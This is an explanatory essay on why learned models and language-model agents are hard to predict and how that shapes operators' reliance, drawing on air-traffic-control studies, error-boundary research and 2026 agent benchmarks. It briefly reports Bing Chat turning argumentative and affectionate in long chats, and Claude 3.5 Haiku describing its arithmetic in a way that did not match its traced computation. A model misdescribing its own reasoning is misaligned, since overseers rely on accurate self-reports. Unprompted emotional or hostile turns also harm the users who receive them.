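# How the unpredictability of learned models affects operators' willingness to rely on them

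## What it means to rely on a machine and to predict it

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Doctors already use such models to predict which patients are likely to return to hospital within a month, and judges use them to predict which offenders are likely to reoffend. An operator is a person who uses or supervises such a system at work and can accept, correct or override what it does. Operators often cannot tell in advance when a learned model will fail, or explain afterwards why it did. Many people believe that this makes operators less willing to rely on these models, especially in safety-critical work, where a failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Testing that belief requires distinguishing between trust, reliance, reliability and predictability, which are easily confused.

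In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. An automated agent handled the sector's routine work. When it detected a conflict, such as two aircraft converging at the same altitude, it displayed a new heading for one of them. Controllers could execute the heading as given, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. In the Swedish simulations, they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft.

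At the start of 2026, the tools used in real control rooms flagged possible conflicts and predicted flight paths but did not suggest actions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Eurocontrol's ARGOS, the closest to an automated decision-maker, was a prototype built on heuristics rather than recent AI methods. But controllers are likely to face the choice between accepting and rejecting a suggested action in the future. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a study based on observations of and interviews with controllers in two UK operations rooms, lists this as one of two potential uses of AI agents there. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller supervises, stepping in when a proposed action looks wrong.

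### Trusting a system and relying on it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in control. In their account, beliefs about a system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on it, but many things can keep a person from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but run out of time to engage it.

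A person may also have to rely on a system they think little of, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. And people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own route-finding, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

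An override is weak evidence of what the operator thinks of the machine, and even weaker evidence that the machine was wrong. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, set out to explain an earlier experiment in which some of the advice given to controllers replayed their own previous solutions. The controllers thought this advice came from automation, and they rejected it in 25% of cases. Perhaps they disliked the source, found the display unclear, or would have solved the same conflict differently on another day. Anyone who counts every rejection as distrust of unpredictable machines will include some rejections like these.

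Questionnaires do not solve the problem. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and they argue that researchers cannot tell from trust scores which people do this. People rate the system as a whole, but they decide whether to accept or override its advice case by case. A person can give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with them, without having judged whether a given piece of advice was good.

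Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the older terms for faulty reliance. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people left working around it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, undermining the controllers' potential benefits.

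False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one pair of aircraft in a thousand is in conflict. A detector that catches every conflict and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless pairs will still raise about ten false alarms for each real one, so a controller who ignores its alarms will be right about ten times out of eleven.

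Misuse and disuse describe habits. Over-reliance and under-reliance are more useful terms for single decisions. Over-reliance means following a system when checking or overriding it would have given a better result, and under-reliance means rejecting or overriding it when following it would have been better. An operator can do both with the same tool in one shift.

### Reliable, predictable, explainable

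Lee and See name three grounds for trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, which includes its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. A controller near an airport would have little reason to trust a conflict solver built for high-altitude traffic, even if it had a good record and sound methods. In Lee and See's account, trust based on several grounds tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one, which can collapse quickly. Few operators can follow how a trained network reaches its output, so their trust in learned models has to rest mostly on performance. Because performance covers both reliability and predictability, the two are easy to mistake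 for each other.

Reliability and predictability are separate properties. Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a given person can foresee what the system will do, including when it will fail. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is never right, but its owner can predict the error and subtract it. Lee and See report a similar pattern in experiments on industrial automation, where a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

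In *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), a UK air traffic controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed around a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding out the spurious ones. Another said a tool was 90% "spot on" and described the feeling in the remaining cases as "I've been caught out here before." Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" to describe where a tool deserves more or less confidence. They conclude that a tool need not be perfectly dependable to be useful, so long as controllers know these contours. The interviews concern conventional software and cannot show how often controllers are right about where to trust a tool, but they do show that working operators judge a tool by how it performs in particular situations, and seldom by its average performance.

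Predictability, unlike reliability, also depends on the person using the system. An experienced operator may easily predict a tool that confuses a newcomer, although its error rate is the same for both. People may also feel able to predict a system (its perceived predictability) when they cannot.

An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical military analyst who uses an image classifier to sort enemy vehicles by type. The explanation for one classification highlights the vehicle's camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints any pattern on any vehicle, and infers that the classifier may be mistaken. The explanation is useful because it exposes the model's unreliability on this kind of case. If a vehicle then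 appears in a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training data, the software can still produce an explanation, but it may be meaningless and could mislead an analyst who has nothing else to go on. So a model can produce explanations without being predictable. Conversely, a controller who has learned that a tool goes wrong over one stretch of airspace can foresee the failure without knowing its cause.

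Explanations also don't necessarily increase reliance. Westin and colleagues showed controllers some suggested headings as a bare line, some with a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid, and some with a written reason added. They expected controllers to accept more suggestions when the display was fuller, but found no significant main effect, and acceptance tended to be lower with fuller displays. They think detail about the intended gap between the aircraft made it easier for controllers to notice that they would have preferred a different gap. If so, the explanations helped controllers judge the suggestions, and any drop in acceptance had good reasons behind it.

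### The error boundary

All of this becomes easier to state with one definition. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write x for an input, such as a patient's record, and h(x) for the action that a model recommends on it. The model's error boundary is a function f that takes the input and the recommendation and returns "right" or "wrong":

f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The error boundary separates the cases where the model's output is correct from those where it is wrong. An operator who knew this boundary would know exactly when to override the model. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which is where the model's answer changes, say from "will be readmitted" to "will not".

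Operators have a rough idea of when a machine is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues describe this mental model as a function that maps the features a person can see to a decision about whether to trust the machine. When the mental model is wrong about a case, the operator either accepts bad advice or rejects good advice.

Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. If a readmission model always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and never fails on anyone else, a doctor can learn that rule in one sentence. If it fails on only 90% of those patients, the rule is still useful but has exceptions, and Bansal and colleagues call such a boundary more stochastic. The term can be slightly misleading, because the model may involve no chance at all. Its failures may depend on something in the data that the doctor never sees. Patients who differ in that respect look identical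 to the doctor, so the errors seem scattered, though someone with that information might find a pattern.

### A less accurate aid can be the better one

Suppose an operator faces 1,000 cases of various kinds and, working alone, gets 85% of each kind right. Two decision aids are available.

Aid A is 80% accurate, so it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. All of them fall within a group of 300 cases that the operator can recognise on sight, so A is right on only a third of that group and on all of the other 700 cases. A sensible operator follows A on those 700 and works alone on the 300. Operators working alone are right 85% of the time, which adds 255 right answers to A's 700, for a total of 955.

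Aid B is 90% accurate, so it makes only 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but the operator cannot tell which cases those are. Since B is more likely to be right than the operator on any given case, the best available policy is to follow B every time, which gives 900 correct decisions.

| How the operator works | Right with aid A | Right with aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on every case | 850 | 850 |
| Following the aid on every case | 800 | 900 |
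| Following the aid except where the operator expects it to fail | 955 | no such policy, since nothing marks the failures |

A buyer who compared only accuracy figures would choose B and get 55 fewer right answers per thousand cases. If B's errors were visibly marked, the operator could take over those 100 cases and get 85 of them right, for a total of 985 instead of 900. If A's errors were as scattered as B's, the operator would do best to switch A off and get 850 right alone.

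With B, the operator accepts 100 wrong answers, but would have got 85 of those cases right working alone. Someone scoring the operator's behaviour afterwards would count those 85 cases as over-reliance, even though no policy open to the operator at the time would have done better.

The example depends on several assumptions, some of which can be relaxed more than others. The operator has to recognise the 300 bad cases, but not perfectly. If the operator misses some at random and follows A on them, A still beats B as long as the operator catches about 65% of the group. Wrongly taking over safe cases does less harm, since the operator could do so in as many as 366 of the 700 and still finish ahead of B.

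The operator also has to be good at the cases where A is bad. An operator who gets fewer than two-thirds of them right, or 200 of the 300, would be better off with B. The assumption that the operator can do this is often doubtful, because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for a person too. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, discuss a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped them judge when to defer to it, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggested that one possible reason was that the people and the model had similar error boundaries, which would mean that people who recognized when the model was likely to be wrong were often wrong on the same cases themselves.

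This example assumes that B's errors are unrelated to the operator's. The operator would then gain nothing by also solving every case and comparing answers. On a yes-or-no question, the two would disagree in 220 cases and B would be right in 135 of them, so the operator should still accept B's answer. A confidence score that separated B's good answers from its bad ones would change this calculation.

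The example also treats every error as equally bad and leaves out the operator's time. In a control room, a needless turn wastes fuel while a missed conflict can kill people, and one person may not be able to work 300 cases by hand.

Finally, A has to keep making the same kinds of error. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when the errors change. Online workers played a game in which an assistant, right 80% of the time, judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so players who always accepted or always ignored the assistant earned nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn which kinds of object it misjudged. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Scores improved if the change brought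 no new kinds of error. But teams whose assistant began to fail on objects it had previously got right did worse than teams whose assistant had stayed at 80%. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate model on elderly patients, and the developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that errs on those patients.

The game had deliberately simple boundaries and a task at which no player could be an expert, so it shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The most important assumption, that an operator can recognise where the aid goes wrong, is also the hardest to meet with learned models. Tomsett and colleagues describe a model's error boundary as "hardly self-explanatory" when the model takes in many features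 or sorts its inputs into many classes.

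## Why trained networks are hard to predict and to explain

A learned model's error boundary is a by-product of training that nobody designs, and developers often know little more about its shape than operators do. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network's features are the internal patterns it ends up using.

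Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare deep neural networks with a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The linear model has one weight for each input, so each input's effect on the prediction is easy to see. A deep network has millions or billions of weights, and each affects the output only in combination with many others. Rudner and Toner think the phrase "black box" is not quite right, because researchers can read every number in the network and fully understand the arithmetic. But researchers struggle to connect those numbers to concepts people use, such as those that would explain why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

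### Training keeps whatever works

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to drive a military vehicle. He steered for a few minutes while the computer recorded the camera images and his steering, then let the network take over. On one drive, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. It took extensive testing to find the cause. The network had been using roadside grass to tell which way the road went, and the bridge looked different.

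Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, measured this weakness in a network trained on less than two miles of highway. Throughout the training drive, grass filled the upper left corner of the image. The patch of grass grew as the vehicle drifted left and needed to turn more sharply right, so the network learned to steer by the size of the patch and largely ignored the middle and bottom of the image. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaces the grass. In a test on 180 images, the average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail, and Pomerleau concluded that the network would have driven off the road there.

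Researchers now call such features shortcuts. Training selects only for low error on the training examples. Shortcuts lower that error, but they stop working when conditions change.

Pomerleau's first attempt at a fix made the steering worse. Adding random speckle to the training images is a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details, but the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the clearest thing in the picture. Pomerleau then had the computer add or remove whole shapes, mostly near the upper corners of the image, in three out of every four presentations. The retrained network steered about as well past guardrails as elsewhere. But this fix required Pomerleau to know roughly what might appear at the roadside and where, so it can't prepare a network for things the developer hasn't thought of, such as bridges.

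Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't always help either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) recounts a case in which neural networks predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die much better than traditional methods did. But in the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A model that learned this pattern would rate asthma patients as low-risk. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, because the data didn't show that the hospitals treated these patients faster.

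### Networks that score alike and behave differently

Shortcuts are harder to manage because networks trained on the same data often use different ones, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on a standard test, which uses new examples of the same kind as the training data.

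One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two curves are nearly identical at first, but at the peak, the first disease infects about 30% of the population at once and the second only 4.5%. If a program fits this model to the early data, its forecast depends on where it starts its search for parameter values.

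D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as a network's starting weights. The networks performed almost identically on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so one network might get 15% right and another 24%. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated images.

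The 50 networks scored equally on ordinary images, but any two of them gave different answers on about 16% of the standard test images and about half the images in a set showing familiar objects in unusual settings. So retraining a network can undo some of what an operator has learned about it, even if its accuracy stays the same. Retrained versions of a larger model trained on far more images disagreed less often, but pairs of them still disagreed on 6% of the standard images and a quarter of the unusual ones.

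D'Amour and colleagues also tested a tool, designed for real clinics, that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in their random starting point for the final stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. They also compared two versions on calibration, or how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The two were nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic using the new camera type could not have told from the standard test which version it had.

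These networks are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The underlying problem is more general, since a test can't distinguish two models that differ only on cases it doesn't include.

Some of the features that networks use are also invisible to people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a dog, for example, still looked like a dog to a person, but a trained network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and built a whole training set this way, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The faint patterns added to the pictures must therefore carry real information about what cats look like. A network that relies on such patterns can make regular errors that look scattered to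 an operator.

### Features that share units

Networks would be easier to predict and explain if developers could inspect them to see which features they use. Pomerleau could partly do this because each of the steering networks had only a handful of units between the camera image and the steering output. A diagram of the weights showed that some units responded to a road in one position. But one unit responded to a road either slightly left or slightly right of centre, so the road's position could not be determined from that unit's activity alone.

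Units in larger networks often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may have more useful features to represent than it has units. It can then represent features as overlapping directions, each a particular pattern of activity across many units, rather than giving each feature its own unit.

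The simplest case has three features and two units. The activity of the two units can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet, and the three features as arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When several features are present, their arrows add up. The network calculates how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the total by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two products. An arrow multiplied this way by itself gives 1, and multiplied by either of the others gives −½. The network then sets negative results to zero, a standard step in many networks.

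| Features present | Readings before the cut | Readings after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the network reads it at its true strength. When two are active, it reads each at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the later layers receive the same input as if none were active. Someone who tested the features only one at a time would find no errors and would wrongly expect every combination to be read correctly.

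This persists through training because combinations may be rare. If each of the three features appears independently in one case in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about three cases in ten thousand. The network gains a third feature and makes only a few errors. Tests tend to miss the problem for the same reason. A test with 1,000 cases has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no combinations. Real networks have many more units, so their features can overlap less than in this example, but they also have many more features that can interfere with each other.

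### More inputs than anyone can test

Nobody can determine how a network will behave by testing it on every possible input, even when the inputs are tiny. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. That is about 10²³⁶, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these images are meaningless speckle that no camera would produce, but nobody has an exact rule for identifying the ones that matter.

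A device can be trustworthy even when it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A pocket calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers accepts about 10²⁰ pairs, and nobody has tested every one. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) compares a real calculator with an imaginary multiplier that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Worden argues that if this multiplier passed 120 tests, they would show only that those 120 entries are right. People trust a real calculator because engineers have a short theory of how it works that covers every pair of numbers, and the tests confirm the theory. A trained network is more like the table, because the only complete theory of it is the list of its weights.

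Safety engineers made a similar objection long before modern language models. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the AI safety institute MIRI, quotes a 2009 work by Nusser. According to Nusser, engineers distrusted even neural networks that were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove that the networks would perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Mathematicians can now prove limited properties of some networks, but the overview points out that a proof covers only the conditions its designers thought to specify.

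### Chance and long tasks

The image classifiers above always give the same answer to the same image, but a language model usually doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

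Even then, two identical requests can produce different text, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a data centre, the order of additions can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and all the later text builds on that token.

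This matters most for AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), coding agents attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that runs in this experiment diverged within the first few percent of the text. It also reports that, with this much variation, detecting a true improvement of two percentage points would take about nine full runs of the 500 tasks, and detecting an improvement of one point would take about 36.

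Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, and 90% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable. So a change in reliability too small to notice on a single step can decide whether the agent is useful. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but a mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, which became argumentative or declared affection for users during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

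### Measurements of agents in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, and GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. For each task, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, then averaged the results over all tasks. The score is 1 for a task that the model always or never solves, and 0 for one that it solves half the time.

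Two agents can both succeed in 60% of runs and still score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An operator could learn which tasks the first agent fails, but the second has no such fixed set of failures.

Consistency was low across all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where possible, so random sampling explains only part of the variation.

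*WatchPoint* (2026) tested whether feedback from a simulated user improves a coding agent's work. The simulated user stepped in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts with and without it should have been identical. Even at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With another coding model, 12.7% of tasks changed.

Other studies distinguish between tasks an agent can solve and tasks it solves every time. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that the gap between succeeding at least once in three runs and succeeding in all three often exceeded 20%. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which includes planning and scheduling problems from operations research, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once in three runs, but only 7 in all three.

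One of the most recent results is an exception. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. It solved 42 tasks in every run and 6 in none, so success varied between runs on only two.

| Agent and tasks | Runs | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy planning problems | 3 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
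| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, medium | 3 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard | 3 | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-6 Astra would score about 0.97 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula. Its results hardly varied even though its methods did, which is what most operators would want. On a task that involved cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, for example, it succeeded all five times but took between two and seven batches of actions.

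It isn't clear how far this generalises. The desktop tasks took about 90 seconds on average, and several other models also scored around 90%, so there was little room for inconsistency. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than any model that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Either the easier tasks or the better model could explain the difference. But the result shows that inconsistency is not a fixed property of language-model agents.

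Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Confidence helps with that only if it is higher on successes than on failures. Recent models had generally improved in this respect on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest had become worse.

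Some apparent unpredictability comes from errors in the tests. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys and other errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results better, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

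### What more observation can fix

Some of this unpredictability comes from ignorance, which more observation can reduce, and some comes from chance. Shortcuts belong to the first kind because they are fixed once a network is trained. Pomerleau's network would have steered badly past that guardrail every time, so a single drive over the right bridge would have exposed the problem, but it is hard to think of the right test.

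Underspecification involves chance only during training. Nobody can predict how the next retinal classifier will handle photographs from an unfamiliar camera, but once a clinic has a particular version, it can test that version on its own photographs. Superposition doesn't involve chance; researchers can inspect every weight but lack a good method for interpreting them. Observing a model's behavior helps, but there are too many possible inputs to observe them all. Developers can reduce that number by restricting the conditions in which people use the model.

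When a model's outputs are sampled at random, an operator can estimate the odds more accurately by running it more times, but still can't know what the next result will be. The estimate also improves slowly. An agent with only a 55% chance of success on a task will still succeed five times in a row in about one out of twenty five-run tests, so an operator who has watched five good runs should not be very confident about the sixth.

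*SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports results for several models that each attempted the same expense-reimbursement task three times. Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Doubao scored 0.10 every time, so its results were easier to plan for even though it performed worse.

Developers can remove much of the randomness by fixing the random seed and the order of the arithmetic, though this usually slows the model. An agent would then respond identically each time it received the same request. But operators rarely make exactly the same request twice. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models' success rates fell, although most of those models handled broken tools and changed data formats well. A repeatable agent could still succeed when asked to "cancel my subscription" and fail when asked to "end my plan".

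### Is the unpredictability inherent?

Worden takes the strongest position, arguing that nobody, not even a future superintelligence, will ever have a tractable theory of a large neural network, because such a theory would have to list billions of weights. The only way to find out what the network does with an input would be to run it on that input, so success on one case would not guarantee success on a similar one.

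That conclusion goes too far, because people can predict how often something will fail without any theory of how it works. If the 120 tests of Worden's lookup-table multiplier were a random sample of the multiplications its users will request, 120 successes would justify 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 2.5% of them. The sample would not show which multiplications fail, and the estimate would be worthless if users started making different kinds of request. A failure rate of 2.5% would also be far too high for a safety-critical system. But the estimate would still be a valid prediction from tests alone, which Worden's argument rules out.

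Average performance is often easy to forecast. The 50 image classifiers that behaved so differently on pixelated pictures all scored within a fraction of a percentage point on the standard test. Since 2020, researchers have also been able to use a language model's size, amount of training text and computing power to estimate, before training it, its average error in predicting text. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted a set of engineering design tasks three times, and the 95% interval for its average score ran only from 0.305 to 0.326. According to the paper, this interval does not predict the result of a new run.

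An operator may be able to forecast how often a model will be wrong without knowing which cases it will get wrong, just as an insurer can forecast how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. That may be enough for a hospital manager deciding whether to buy the model, but it is not enough for a doctor deciding whether to follow its recommendation for one patient.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside networks, challenges Worden's claim more directly. Pomerleau had an early success with a network in which two of the four internal units seemed to do harm, because they suppressed the correct steering direction for almost every position of the road. He systematically varied the road's position and angle and recorded each unit's effect on the output. He found that the two units also suppressed wrong directions, which the other two did only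 partly. The method also showed that another network, trained without left turns, would have steered badly on one, a fault that was not visible in the diagram of its weights. So Pomerleau did get from the weights to a general statement about what the network would do, though the network was tiny and the road images were simple.

By 2021, researchers had tools for studying much larger networks, but these explained only part of the networks' behavior. Rudner and Toner describe saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification. One map showed that a network identified a sailboat partly from the surrounding sea. A developer could reasonably suspect a shortcut, but the map did not show how the network would classify a sailboat on a trailer. Camburu adds that a single output can have several correct explanations. If a model calls a review positive whenever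 it contains "superb" or "delightful", and a review contains both, either word is enough to explain the answer, and deleting only one of them does not change it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces some of the computations inside a working language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features associated with Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They had predicted this effect, which is strong evidence that they had found a real intermediate step. They also traced how the model added two-digit numbers. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described the method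 taught in schools, with a carried 1, which did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that one popular tool for separating overlapping features was worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team gave the tool lower priority. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now well out of date, and newer tools may do better on newer models.

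Results like these count against Worden's claim that no useful theory of a large network is possible. Researchers don't need a theory of the whole network to make correct predictions about part of it. But an operator needs to know before acting whether the model will fail on the case at hand, and a trace that takes hours arrives too late. Tools that forecast success case by case try to avoid this problem by learning from a model's past results, without explaining how it produced them.

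## Four views of when operators can rely on an unpredictable model

Operators usually have to act before anyone could trace what a model is doing. People disagree about what, if anything, can justify relying on it anyway. Some think the operator must be able to foresee what the model will do. Others think a good record is enough, even if nobody knows how the model works. Some psychologists worry that people who supervise machines stop watching closely and lose the skill to correct them. Engineers who assess safety-critical systems tend to care more about which limits on the whole system have been tested than about the operator's judgement.

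### Operators must be able to foresee the result

People who put anticipation first think operators in war and medicine should rely only on models whose results they can foresee. A commander who orders a strike answers for the people it kills, and a doctor who prescribes a drug answers for what it does to the patient. But it is unfair to blame people for results they could not have foreseen. If nobody can foresee what a model will do, either nobody answers for the harm or someone is blamed unfairly, and people who hold this view think neither is acceptable in war or medicine.

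The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbids strikes if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, commanders cannot exercise the "reasonable judgment" these rules require when nobody can reconstruct why a system chose a target. Lawyers are still debating whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its outcome, which is the first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026).

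*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) includes anticipation in its definition of trust. It uses "contract" to mean any behaviour a person counts on from a model, such as scoring loan applicants correctly or treating racial groups equally. On this definition, a person trusts the model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The purpose of trust is to anticipate that the model will keep the contract when the outcome is uncertain. The question of trust doesn't arise if the person has nothing to lose.

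Contracts explain how someone can trust and distrust the same machine. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was sure that a word processor would handle simple documents and just as sure that it would crash on long ones. Their own example is a credit-scoring model that is right half the time. Suppose it is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the groups are equally large. A loan officer who knows this can follow the model on salaried applicants, do the opposite on self-employed ones, and be right 80% of the time. They argue that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall performance than on whether the user can see roughly where its error boundary lies.

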